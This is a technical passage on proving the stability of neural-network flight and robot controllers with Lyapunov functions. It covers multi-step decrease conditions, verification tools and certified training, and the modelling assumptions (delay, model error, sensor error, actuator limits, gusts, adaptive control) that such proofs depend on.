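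In their 2026 theorem, Han and colleagues average the decrease over M flights of T steps. They aim for mean-square stability, which means that the expected squared deviation tends to zero. A steady disturbance like w prevents this, so the definition suits only noise that fades as the state approaches the equilibrium.

A discrete-time check also misses the motion between samples. The linearised pitch model completes one oscillation in 3.5 s, and over that time every deviation shrinks to 35% of its size. The squared distance α² + q² therefore falls by 88% between samples taken 3.5 s apart, and it meets the decrease condition from every state. With samples 0.001 s apart, it fails the condition in 42% of directions. The 3.5 s check correctly shows that the motion converges, but it misses a large excursion in which the squared distance, starting from α = 1° and q = 0, doubles within the first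 0.8 s.

### Allowing V to rise for a few steps

Long and colleagues make deliberate use of the longer interval. Their multi-step condition, which they adapt from work on predictive control, is

[σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] / M < V(x)

where xᵢ is the state i steps after x. The weights σᵢ cannot be negative and must average at least 1. With M = 1 this is the ordinary decrease condition. Suppose M = 2, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, and V goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to 0.6. The one-step condition fails, but the weighted average is (0.48 + 0.96)/2 = 0.72, so the two-step condition holds.

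Requiring a weighted average of the next M values of V to be below V(x) still proves convergence. At least one of those values must be lower than V(x), since otherwise their weighted average would not be. Applying the condition again from that state, and repeating, gives a sequence of states, never more than M steps apart, along which V keeps falling. The shell argument from the one-step proof then shows that V tends to zero along this sequence. Between these states V can rise, but only by a limited factor, because the closed loop can amplify a deviation only by a limited factor in fewer than M steps. The whole motion therefore converges to the equilibrium, and motions that start close to it stay close.

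Under this condition, squared distance becomes a valid certificate for the linearised pitch model, falling by 65% from every state after half an oscillation (1.75 s). A longer interval also allows a coarser grid. Over 0.1 s, V = 3.56α² − αq + 1.16q² falls more than 80 times as far as over one millisecond, while the margin grows by only about 15%, so the grid could be about 70 times coarser.

#### The bound on the discount factor

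Long and colleagues first apply the idea to x' = 2x + u, where the one-step matrix inequalities gave a threshold of 0.809 for γ. Using two steps with weights of 1.54 and 0.46 lowers this threshold to 0.623, and it approaches the true value of 1/3 as more steps are added.

The example is less convincing than it looks because a quadratic V in a linear loop with one state changes by the same factor at every step, so it cannot rise first and fall later. The multi-step and one-step conditions therefore hold for the same values of γ, and any gain comes from the method of proof.

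That method also seems to contain an error. In the printed inequalities, the matrix that should limit the bound on γ has a minus sign, so the matrix can be arbitrarily large. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the inequalities would certify γ = 0.3, where the state grows by 8% per step. With only that sign corrected to match the proof, weights of 1.54 and 0.46 give a bound of 0.97, which is worse than the one-step result. The loop is stable for every γ above 0.623, but these inequalities do not prove it. The general convergence argument does not depend on them.

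#### Policies that are already trained

The more useful application is to policies that swing a pendulum or a pole upright. The pendulum's motor can supply only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so it must swing back and forth to build momentum, and it is hard to find a V that decreases at every step. Long and colleagues take a finished policy and train two networks. One corrects the critic to form V, and the other outputs the weights σᵢ for each state. The hinge loss penalizes violations of the multi-step condition, with a required decrease of 2%.

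For the pendulum, Long and colleagues used M = 15 and tested policies from three standard learning algorithms. All 10,000 sampled states passed for each policy. For the cart-pole, they used M = 20 and only two of the algorithms, because the third had produced a policy that failed from some starting states. All 1,000,000 sampled states passed. Training the certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart-pole. According to a summary of the work, the learned weights favoured the end of the horizon, with 30–38% of the total on the last fifth of the steps. The learned condition therefore mostly allows the Lyapunov function to rise early if it falls later.

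These results are strong evidence, but they cover only sampled states. The cart-pole's state has four dimensions, so a million points would make a grid with only about 32 points per axis, and Long and colleagues do not include a margin to account for the states between samples.

#### Policies trained together with V

In a second set of experiments, the policy and V are trained together, and a verifier then checks the whole region. The weights are fixed here because existing verifiers struggle with weights chosen by a network. The three systems are a pendulum, a path-following vehicle and a planar quadrotor with six state variables. The table gives the volume of the certified sublevel set and the share of the training box that it fills.

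| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | Share of the box, M = 1 to M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 7% to 16% |
| Path-following vehicle | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 61% to 66% |
| Planar quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 3.8% to 4.2% |

The pendulum's region more than doubles, but the other two grow by only about 10%. The quadrotor's region has six dimensions, so 10% more volume extends it by about 1.6% along each one.

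Verification takes longer with more steps because the program must bound every intermediate state. According to the same summary of Long and colleagues' work, verifying the pendulum took 11.7 s with one step and 39.2 s with three, and the quadrotor took more than 5,600 s with three. Each step in these models is 0.05 s, so three steps cover 0.15 s. A flight controller running at 1,000 steps per second would need M = 150 to cover the same time.

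#### The cost for flight limits

A state that starts inside the certified set can leave it temporarily, which matters if the edge of the set represents a limit on angle of attack or load. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the condition allows V to rise to five times its current value at the next step, provided that V is low enough one step later. If V is quadratic, the state can then be more than twice as far from equilibrium. For example, if the set extends to an angle of attack of 10°, an aircraft that starts at that limit could reach 22° and return without violating the condition.

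The verifier also checks that the next M states stay inside the training box. The box therefore limits the state at every step, and an engineer can set its bounds to match the flight limits.

Another remedy is to build a one-step Lyapunov function from the multi-step one. For the weights 0.4 and 1.6, take

W(x) = V(x) + 0.8V(x₁)

In one step, W changes by 0.2V(x₁) + 0.8V(x₂) − V(x), which the two-step condition makes negative. (Long and colleagues print a different formula, with weights that shrink geometrically, but its value can rise, for instance when V goes from 1 to 4 and then to 0.1.) Because V is never larger than W, an aircraft that starts where W is below the limit on V keeps V below that limit at every step. These starting states form a smaller set than the certified set, so part of the volume gained from the multi-step condition is lost.

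## Proving the decrease for every state in a region

A verifier computes an upper bound on V(x') − V(x) that holds for a whole set of states. If the bound is negative, the set contains no counterexample. If it is positive, the set may contain a counterexample or the bound may be too loose, so the verifier splits the set and bounds each piece. Once every piece of a region has a negative bound, V decreases from every state in the region. The grid check used the same principle, but with one set of Lipschitz constants everywhere, whereas a verifier computes a new bound for each piece.

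### Solvers for real numbers and for switches

Chang and colleagues used the solver dReal, which searches the region for a state at which V does not fall. It replaces each variable with an interval, then repeatedly discards the intervals that cannot contain such a state and halves the rest. If nothing is left, V decreases throughout the region. If an interval smaller than a set tolerance remains, dReal reports a possible violation, which can be a false alarm.

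This approach handles sines, products and tanh functions directly, but interval bounds loosen quickly as a network gets deeper. Wei and colleagues timed dReal on a pendulum, using it only to prove that V is positive. It took 0.06 s when V had two layers, 55 s with three and more than an hour with four.

Mixed-integer programming suits networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Apart from that switch, such a network is linear. Suppose a neuron's input h is known to lie between −2 and 3, and call its output z. In the encoding that Ledesma Martin and Pauli use, the neuron becomes

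h = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ 3a, 0 ≤ s ≤ 2(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

With a = 1, s must be zero and the output equals the input. With a = 0, the output is zero and the input is −s. These constraints reproduce the neuron exactly. The solver then looks for the state and switch settings that maximize V(x') − V(x). A negative maximum proves that V decreases at every state in the region. If the maximum is positive, the solver returns the state where V increases most. Twenty undecided neurons allow about a million combinations of settings. The solver can usually rule out most of them in groups, but in the worst case each extra undecided neuron doubles the work.

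Equations of motion are rarely piecewise linear, so they don't fit this encoding. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) therefore approximated them with a third network, alongside those for the policy and V. They applied the method to a pendulum, a planar quadrotor and a quadrotor moving in three dimensions, and believed they were the first to train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together in this way. The proof is exact, but it applies to the approximating network rather than to the original equations of motion.

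In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), Wu, Clark and colleagues kept the real equations and enclosed them between certified bounds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli build on this method by dividing the region into cells and bounding the equations in each cell between two linear functions. The computed maximum change in the Lyapunov function is then an upper bound on the true maximum, so a negative value still proves the decrease.

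The largest system that Wu and colleagues reported was a six-state model of a vertical take-off aircraft moving in a vertical plane. Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code. The proof was supposed to leave out only states with every coordinate within 0.1 of zero, but the program skipped any state with at least one coordinate in that range, which is 47% of the box instead of a millionth. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023, training on this system no longer succeeded, and their largest remaining result was a four-state cart-pole.

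### Bound propagation on the one-state system

Bound propagation carries linear upper and lower bounds through a network, layer by layer. It takes much less computation than mixed-integer programming and runs well on graphics processors. The best-known bound propagation program is α,β-CROWN, which Yang and colleagues extended to handle equations of motion. The method is called branch and bound when it is combined with splitting regions into pieces.

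The clipped policy from the previous section, u = −1.5x limited to ±1, is small enough to verify by hand. For positive x, a single ReLU neuron describes the whole loop:

x' = 0.5x + 1.5 · max(0, x − 2/3)

In this example, V = x² and x ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. V decreases by at least 0.0675 from every state in this interval, so any failure below to prove the decrease is due to the method.

Plain interval arithmetic does badly. The term 2x lies between 0.6 and 1.8 and the command between −1 and −0.45, so x' could be as high as 1.35 and V could rise by 1.73. This bound combines the largest state with the command for the smallest one. Linear bounds avoid the mismatch by keeping everything as a function of x:

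1. The neuron's output is 0 at x = 0.3 and 0.233 at x = 0.9, and it never rises above the straight line between these points. This gives x' ≤ 1.083x − 0.175.
2. The next state lies between 0.15 and 0.8. On that range x'² stays below its own chord, 0.95x' − 0.12.
3. The present value x² stays above its tangent at the midpoint, 1.2x − 0.36.
4. Putting these together gives V(x') − V(x) ≤ 0.074 − 0.171x.

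The right-hand side is largest at x = 0.3, where it is +0.0225, so the proof fails. Cutting the interval at 0.6 and repeating the four steps on each half gives:

| Interval | Bound on x' | Bound on V(x') − V(x) | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.083x − 0.175 | +0.0225 | −0.0675 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.5x | −0.045 | −0.0675 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.667x − 0.7 | −0.1475 | −0.17 |

Both halves pass. In the left half the neuron is always off, so step 1 is exact. In the right half the neuron can still switch, but the chords and tangents lie closer to the curves. The loop is symmetric, so the result also holds from −0.9 to −0.3.

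Near the equilibrium at zero, the four steps succeed on an interval only if its upper end is less than 2.73 times its lower end. Thirteen more intervals extend the proof from 0.3 down to a millionth, but no finite number of intervals reaches zero. A verifier can therefore leave a far smaller unproven region around the equilibrium than a grid can, but proving the decrease in that region requires another argument.

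With more state variables, the pieces are boxes, and halving a box along every axis produces 64 smaller boxes for six variables and 4,096 for twelve. Verifiers therefore split boxes along one axis at a time, and only where the bound has failed.

### Why the quadrotor always had counterexamples

Yang and colleagues wanted a proof for a planar quadrotor, whose six states are its two position coordinates, its tilt, and their rates of change. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box and then took the largest sublevel set that fit inside it. Under that requirement, the search for counterexamples always found one.

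The old requirement that V decrease everywhere in the box was hardest to meet at the corners. The box extends to 0.75 m in position, 90° of tilt, 4 m/s and 3 rad/s, so at a corner the quadrotor is on its side, off target, moving fast and still rotating. Yang and colleagues explain that V can decrease everywhere in the box only if the whole box lies in the region of attraction, which is unlikely for a box of this size. The corners also take up more of the box as the number of states grows. An ellipsoid that just touches the sides of its box fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 1.6% in eight. The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, so for such a V the old requirement applied mostly to states that the final certificate would not have covered anyway.

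The sublevel-set loss removed those states from training. The verifier needs a matching condition, because it works on boxes and cannot take a sublevel set as its region. Yang and colleagues have it prove, for every x in the box, that at least one of two statements is true:

- V falls by a fixed fraction and the next state is still in the box.
- V(x) is at least ρ.

For each piece of the state space, the verifier computes bounds to show either that V decreases throughout the piece or that V exceeds ρ there, which puts the piece outside the region being certified. Either result is enough. A piece in a far corner passes immediately because V is above ρ there. The program then repeats the proof with different values of ρ to find the largest one for which every piece passes.

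Requiring the next state to stay in the box also allows the sides of the box to cut off the certified set, which previously had to fit entirely inside. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state loop in which every step multiplies the state by 0.9. With V equal to squared distance and a box from −1 to 1 on each axis, the old method certifies the circle of radius 1, while the new one certifies the whole square, which has 27% more area. The new condition also certified larger regions for pendulum and path-following networks that Wu and colleagues had already trained, without retraining them.

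With the new condition, the quadrotor proof succeeded in 1.1 hours. Yang and colleagues then turned to a second quadrotor, which has no direct access to its state and has to hold a constant height using a lidar that measures distances along several beams. One network estimates the state from those distances, and the policy acts on the estimate. The proof must also cover the estimation errors, which raises the number of variables from four (height, tilt and their rates) to eight. It took 8.9 hours, and Yang and colleagues describe it as the first formal neural certificate for a quadrotor that does not measure its full state.

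The networks in both proofs are small. Each policy has two layers of eight neurons, and V is a quadratic.

### Training with the verifier's bounds

A policy with no counterexamples can still be slow to verify because its bounds are loose. For example, no state in the interval from 0.3 to 0.9 violated the decrease, but the bound there was +0.0225. An ordinary decrease loss is zero on this interval, so it doesn't change the policy.

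Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train on the bound itself. Linear bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can push them below zero. The training set is a set of boxes covering the whole region. After each pass through the data, the program halves every box whose bound is still positive, along the axis that lowers the loss most. For the six-state quadrotor, training started with about 46,000 boxes and finished with 29 million, of which 95.6% already had a proof. The verifier then starts from these boxes and splits only those without a proof.

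Training on bounds, like training on the ordinary loss, could lower the loss by shrinking the certified set to almost nothing. Shi and colleagues therefore add a term that penalises high values of V when too few random states fall inside the set.

| | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full state: training | 8.1 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Full state: verification | 1.1 hours | 49 s |
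| Full state: volume of certified region | 3.29 | 54.39 |
| Lidar: training | 7.5 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| Lidar: verification | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours |
| Lidar: volume of certified region | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the full-state quadrotor, the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours, so most of the time saved in verification came from moving work into training. The main benefit there is the larger region. With lidar, the total fell from about 9 hours to 2.8. That reduction depended on loading the training boxes into the verifier, which had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the undivided region.

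In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume extends only about 1.9 times as far in each direction. The lidar box is also small, at ±10 cm in height and ±36° in tilt, and the larger certified region fills about 0.1% of it.

### Sharper bounds and exact pieces

Work from the second half of 2026 mostly tries to get a negative bound with fewer pieces. Wei and colleagues do this with derivatives. Let Φ be a quantity that must stay positive, such as the rate at which V falls. If Φ is smooth, then at every state in a box with centre m and half-widths v,

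Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)| · v − ½H‖v‖²

where H limits how sharply Φ can curve. The uncertain part of this bound is the last term, which shrinks to a quarter when the box is halved in size. The uncertainty in a bound based on a Lipschitz constant shrinks only to a half. Wei and colleagues show what this does to the worst-case number of boxes. For a system with six states, making the proof ten times more precise could require a million times as many boxes with the Lipschitz bound, and only a thousand times as many with the curvature bound.

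An ordinary network may have no useful limit on its curvature, so V and the policy are built from layers with a fixed Lipschitz constant, for which H can be calculated. Clipping the commands makes the decrease condition non-smooth, so a special version of the bound is derived for it. Allowing for bounded disturbances makes the proof harder still.

On a cart-pole, proving the decrease took 13 s on a graphics processor, whereas the solver dReal had not finished after four hours. The proof took 506 s for a planar quadrotor and 9.5 hours for an industrial robot arm with eight states. Using a Lyapunov function with half the Lipschitz constant reduced the time for the arm to 5.1 hours.

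*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a V made only of ReLU neurons is linear on each of finitely many pieces. The lowest value of V on a piece is at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive there. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so only the equations of motion need to be bounded. The program lists every piece by crossing from each one to its neighbours, and checks many of them in parallel.

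One comparison tested Hyperlyve against α,β-CROWN and a newer program, Vibecheck, the two programs that took first and second place in the 2026 international competition for neural-network verifiers. The hardest system with a neural controller was a two-link robot arm with four states. Hyperlyve proved the Lyapunov conditions for it in 143 s, and neither of the other two finished within an hour. Vibecheck was faster than Hyperlyve on the Lorenz system, a three-state model with no controller.

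A long search that finds no violation can be weak evidence that none exists. Late in training on the same arm, one candidate V had a violation in just one of its roughly 3,000 pieces. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck found nothing in an hour.

The stability proof by Yarbrough and colleagues has a gap. They prove that the Lyapunov function strictly decreases inside each piece, then argue that no motion can circle forever along the boundaries, because a smooth path cannot follow a surface made of flat faces. With four or more states, however, a circle can fit within a single flat face. This should not matter in practice, because the program's bounds include the edges of each piece, and a negative bound there rules out such a circle directly.

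Checking a ReLU candidate Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A claimed counterexample is easy to confirm, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. Faster programs will therefore be able to check larger candidates, but there will still be a limit on size.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge the certified region of a trained network without retraining it. After proving the decrease over the training box, they extend the proof outwards one ring at a time until a ring fails verification. For the pendulum, this increased the average certified area of their Polyak-Łojasiewicz design about sixfold, from 132 to 821. Both of their test systems have only two state variables.

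### Eight states, and an aircraft's twelve

Of these proofs, the largest that check a neural controller against the actual equations of motion are for the quadrotor with lidar and the industrial robot arm, each with eight state variables. Yarbrough and colleagues reach ten with a model of an epidemic spreading through a network, but it has no controller. The three-dimensional quadrotor of Dai and colleagues may have more, since a rigid body moving freely in space normally needs twelve, but their proof relies on a neural network in place of the equations.

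A rigid aircraft has twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate. The lidar proof had eight and checked 2.7 billion boxes, equivalent to about 15 divisions per axis. At the same resolution, twelve variables would need about 50,000 times as many boxes, and the proof would take nearly five years instead of 0.8 hours.

An autopilot that only holds speed and attitude can leave out four of the twelve state variables, the three position coordinates and the heading, because aerodynamic forces hardly depend on them. With the remaining eight, proving the decrease is feasible for small networks. But each actuator adds at least one state variable, and estimating the state from sensors can double the total, as it did for the quadrotor.

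The Delft pitch model would be comparatively easy to verify. It has two states, or three with the actuator's lag, and verifying a system of that size usually takes seconds or minutes. Someone would first have to freeze the controller's weights and hold the reference constant, because a proof applies to one fixed closed loop.

### What a finished proof covers

A complete proof gives a region from which every trajectory in the model converges to the equilibrium. It often also bounds how fast V falls. For example, if V must fall by at least 10% per step, it is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps. The proof guarantees nothing about states outside the region.

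The region these proofs most often leave out is a ball around the equilibrium. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that, because they leave it out, they have not established asymptotic stability. Yarbrough and colleagues report radii of about 0.1 (after rescaling), 0.01 and 0.0001 for three earlier methods, and 0.000001 for their own. Wei and colleagues exclude a ball of radius 0.3 for their pendulum, whose angle is in radians, and claim only ultimate boundedness.

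*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves the decrease both near the equilibrium and farther away for a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air, a system with three state variables. dReal proves it outside a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Inside that neighbourhood, the proof uses the linearised loop, which dominates close to the equilibrium. For example, if the linear part lowers V at a rate of at least 0.2‖x‖² and the curvature of the equations adds back at most 4‖x‖³, then V falls at every state less than 0.05 from the equilibrium. For the levitated ball, a similar calculation covers any radius below 0.0617, which includes the whole neighbourhood that dReal left out.

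Dai and colleagues do not, in principle, need to exclude a ball around the equilibrium. They require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction of its value, a condition that holds with equality at the equilibrium, and their piecewise-linear encoding can confirm that the maximum violation is exactly zero. The check is still limited by the solver's numerical tolerance.

Tolerances and rounding affect the other methods too. The program of Wei and colleagues can accept a condition that fails by a small amount δ. They require more decrease than they need, so V still falls wherever the extra margin exceeds δ. Rounding is harder to account for, because verifiers of this kind generally treat their arithmetic as exact. A graphics processor often works with about seven significant digits. If V is the difference between two network outputs near 1, its rounding error is around 10⁻⁷. Close to the equilibrium,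 where V might be 10⁻⁶, a required decrease of 1% is only 10⁻⁸. This is smaller than the rounding error, so the computation can't reliably show whether V decreases enough.

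## What a stability proof assumes about the aircraft

A stability proof applies to the equations the verifier used. It usually assumes that the model matches the aircraft's dynamics exactly, that commands take effect at once, and that the policy receives the full state. It usually also assumes that the control surfaces move as far and as fast as commanded, that there are no gusts, and that the network's weights never change. No real aircraft meets all of these conditions. The one-state system x' = 2x + u, where x' is the next state, can show the effect of breaking each condition separately. With the policy u = −1.5x, the next state is 0.5x and V = x² falls by 75% at every step.

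### Errors in the model

Suppose the real system is x' = ax + bu, while the proof used a = 2 and b = 1. The next state is (a − 1.5b)x, and V falls as long as a − 1.5b lies between −1 and 1. If only a is wrong, it can be as high as 2.5. If only b is wrong, the control surface can lose up to a third of its effect. But errors in both add up. If a is 10% higher than assumed and b is 10% lower, V still falls by 28% per step, but if both errors are 15%, the state grows.

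A verifier can account for errors in a and b by treating them as extra variables, each with its own range. The proof then holds for every combination of values in those ranges, though the extra dimensions make verification slower. It covers only the errors included in this way. A bending fuselage or a lagging actuator adds state variables, and no range of values for a and b can represent them.

Wei, Jiang and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, deal with model error during training. A second network, the adversary, learns to disturb the system as badly as it can within set limits, for example by changing a pendulum's mass, length or friction. Training alternates between updating the adversary and updating the policy and V on the disturbed system. The limits are needed because a strong enough adversary could leave the system with no stable equilibrium. The disturbance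 the adversary finds isn't necessarily the worst one, so this is closer to a counterexample search than to a proof. Like Chang and colleagues, Wei, Jiang and colleagues also search for failing states during training.

### Delay

Now let the model be exact but have each command arrive one step late. The system becomes

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − 1.5x(t−1)

From x = 1 with the surface centred, the state goes to 2, 2.5, 2, 0.25, −2.5, −5.4 and −7. It oscillates with an amplitude that grows by 22% per step on average. The policy still issues the command verified in the proof for each state, but the state has changed by the time the command takes effect.

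With a one-step delay, no choice of the gain k makes the system stable. Each step multiplies a motion by a factor z that solves z² − 2z + k = 0. Stability requires both solutions to be smaller than 1 in size, which is impossible because they always add up to 2.

| k | Factor per step, no delay | Factor per step, one step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, but the state still grows by a fixed amount each step |
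| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.58 |

(The table gives absolute values.) A gain of k = 2 is best without delay, but with delay it does worse than k = 1.5. This is a reason to be wary of the signed decrease loss, which pushes k towards 2.

What does help is giving the policy a second input, the command w that it has already sent but that hasn't arrived yet. The policy can then predict the next state, 2x + w, and apply the gain to the prediction:

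u = −1.5(2x + w)

After the first step, the state halves at every step, as it did without delay, but the loop tolerates less model error. It is stable only for a up to 2.2, compared with 2.5 without delay, because the policy now also relies on the model for its prediction.

The proof also has to change, because V = x² no longer describes the whole state. Two aircraft with the same x but different pending commands will move differently. Each time step of delay adds one state variable per control surface. At 1,000 commands per second, a 20 ms delay adds 20 variables per surface, whereas the largest neural proofs so far have eight variables in total. In practice, an engineer would approximate the delay with one or two extra variables and account for the approximation error.

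One step of delay is so damaging here because the uncontrolled state doubles in one step. In continuous time, a policy u = −kx can stabilise a one-state system only if the delay is shorter than about 1.4 doubling times. The airframe that Shamma and Cloutier describe doubles a small deviation in about 0.13 s, so by this rough measure a delay of a few milliseconds is harmless, but with a delay of a few tenths of a second such a policy could not stabilise it.

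### Measurement errors, actuator limits and gusts

If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the policy commands −1.5(x + 0.1), and the state settles at −0.3 instead of zero. For any measurement error of up to 0.1, the state ends up within 0.3 of the equilibrium, so the guarantee weakens from asymptotic stability to ultimate boundedness. If the sensor instead reads only 60% of the true deviation, the effective gain falls to 0.9 and the state grows by 10% per step. Measurement errors are realistic for angle of attack, which an autopilot often has to estimate. A proof can include estimation errors, as the one for the lidar quadrotor did.

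Limiting the surface's deflection to |u| ≤ 1 restricts recovery to |x| < 1. A limit on how fast the surface can move is easier to miss, because a model without actuator dynamics omits it. Suppose the command can change by at most 0.2 per step and the surface starts centred. No policy can then recover from beyond about 0.39, because the surface can't deflect far enough in time. The policy u = −1.5x recovers from 0.25 but not from 0.3, where it brings the state to zero in four steps but leaves the surface deflected at −0.4. The surface can't return to centre quickly enough, so the state overshoots to −0.2 and each further correction comes too late. A one-step check that ignored the rate limit would have passed all of these states.

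Gusts weaken the guarantee near the equilibrium and shrink the region where it holds. With a disturbance of up to 0.1 per step and the limit |u| ≤ 1, the state can only be brought within 0.2 of the equilibrium, and a steady gust can prevent recovery from any state beyond 0.9. A proof can account for gusts of a known maximum size, but it then establishes ultimate boundedness from a smaller region of starting states. If the model allows gusts of any size, however rare, no bound can hold forever.

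### A policy that keeps changing

The last assumption, that the policy is fixed, has a long history in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own gains in flight. Engineers derived many of the update laws from Lyapunov functions. Take ẋ = ax + u with a unknown, the policy u = −kx, and the update law k̇ = x². Pick any constant k* greater than a, and let

V = ½x² + ½(k − k*)²

Then V̇ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x², which is never positive. The deviation x goes to zero, k settles at some value, and the designer never needs to know a.

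The proof is correct for these equations. But suppose the sensor has a constant offset of 0.5, a = 1, and there is a delay of 0.1 s. The gain k keeps growing, because the sensor never reads exactly zero and the update law can only raise k. With this delay, the loop is stable only while k is below about 15. The gain takes roughly an hour to reach that limit, and the sensor reading looks steadily better until then.

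*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that this kind of failure was inherent in the adaptive algorithms of the time. Their stability proofs all assumed that the designer knew the system's relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the command appears. If the model omits an actuator lag, the true relative degree is one higher than the designer assumed, and the proof no longer applies.

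Rohrs and colleagues base their argument on the update law, which multiplies the tracking error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a nonzero average, so the integral drifts without limit. For example, if the two sine waves are in phase and have amplitudes of 0.1 and 1, the average is 0.05, and a gain that adapts at 0.05 per second would change by 180 in an hour. They call this an infinite-gain operator because a bounded error produces an unbounded change.

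They describe two ways to trigger the instability. In the first, the pilot or autopilot commands a sine wave at a frequency where the real system can't follow the reference model. In the second, a disturbance at any frequency, including a constant offset, enters the measured output. Either way, the loop's gain rises until it excites the dynamics that the model left out. They consider the second more worrying because filtering can't easily remove a disturbance that may have any frequency. They call their account of the instability somewhat heuristic and support it with simulations.

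An earlier report by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), under the same title, concluded more bluntly that the physical system "will eventually become unstable" and that the algorithms were unfit for practical use. The 1985 version limits the warning to the algorithms as published and raises the question of how the adaptive systems already in use differ from them.

The paper, which the journal printed with a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström at the end, started an argument. One reply was that a reference signal fixes the problem if it is varied enough to excite the system sufficiently. The ideal adaptive loop then becomes exponentially stable, and so tolerates some model error. Rohrs and colleagues answered that sufficient excitation should not be seen as a "panacea" and that the tolerated error may be extremely small. They also pointed out that their destabilising inputs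 would count as sufficient excitation by the usual measure, so the excitation must be mostly at low frequencies.

Others accepted the criticism and looked for conditions under which adaptation is safe. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) agreed that small, neglected time constants can destroy the property the earlier proofs relied on, and worked on a stability criterion for slow adaptation. Two of the critics and the commentator wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985). Much later, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems with a fully measured state, with flight control in mind. Their method uses projection, which keeps the adapted parameters inside a set boundary. In the example above, a cap of 10 on k would stop the drift well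 short of 15. To choose the cap, the designer needs some of the knowledge about the aircraft that adaptation was supposed to replace.

### Limiting how steep the network can be

The unmodelled part of an aircraft can invalidate a stability proof. One response is to restrict the network so that less has to be proved about it. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) does this for a quadrotor that lands itself. Close to the ground, air from the rotors produces extra forces that are hard to model. The network predicts these forces and a conventional controller cancels them, so the network never flies the quadrotor by itself.

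Spectral normalisation limits the network's Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope. During training, it divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs, so neither can the whole network. The technique works for networks of any size.

The limit is needed because the predicted force and the motor commands depend on each other. The controller therefore uses the previous command to predict the force. A small enough slope guarantees that a change in the command alters the next command by less than the original change, so repeated updates converge.

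The stability proof uses V = ½m‖s‖², where m is the mass and s combines the errors in velocity and position. It gives

V̇ ≤ −(λ − Lρ)‖s‖² + ε‖s‖

Here λ is the smallest feedback gain, L the limit on the network's slope, ε the largest error in the predicted force, and ρ a bound on how much the command changes between updates, relative to s. V falls whenever ‖s‖ is greater than ε/(λ − Lρ), so s is guaranteed to converge exponentially to a ball of that radius. If λ = 5 N per m/s, Lρ = 1 N per m/s and ε = 0.5 N, the radius is 0.125 m/s. Without a network, an unmodelled force of 2 N would give a radius of 0.4 m/s.

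The most important number in this bound, ε, is assumed. Shi, Shi and colleagues support it with tests on new data and leave a rigorous justification to future work. The slope limit could provide part of that justification, because if the true force also had a known maximum slope, the prediction error could grow only so fast between training points. The assumption that the command stops changing whenever s is zero seems too strong, since a quadrotor must keep changing its commands even when it follows a moving path perfectly. The paper's supporting calculation instead bounds the change by a small constant, which would make the final ball slightly larger. The proof also leaves attitude to a separate controller and assumes that the motors respond much faster than the position loop, at more than 5,000 updates per second against about 10.

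The network learned from a single 350 s manual flight. Compared with a plain proportional-derivative controller, it reduced the height error in vertical landings from 0.13 m to zero and cut sideways drift by 90% in one direction and 34% in the other. In landings that also moved horizontally, the height error fell from 0.12 m to zero. The network can't reproduce a force that changes more sharply than the slope limit allows, and the resulting error adds to ε.

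In *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter*, Gu and Kumar (2024) compute the command by adding the output of a neural policy to that of a linear controller. Before training, a program searches for a quadratic V that falls for every network whose slope is below a limit L and for every set of model parameters within given ranges. It repeats the search to find the largest L that works. Reinforcement learning can then choose any network with a slope below L, and only the slope needs to be checked afterwards.

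In the one-state system, let u = −1.5x + n(x), where the network n is zero at x = 0. The next state is 0.5x + n(x), so V falls for every network whose slope stays below 0.5 in magnitude. If a may be anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2, the limit drops to 0.3, because the next state at a = 2.2 is 0.7x + n(x). Replacing −1.5x with −2x would raise the two limits to 1 and 0.8.

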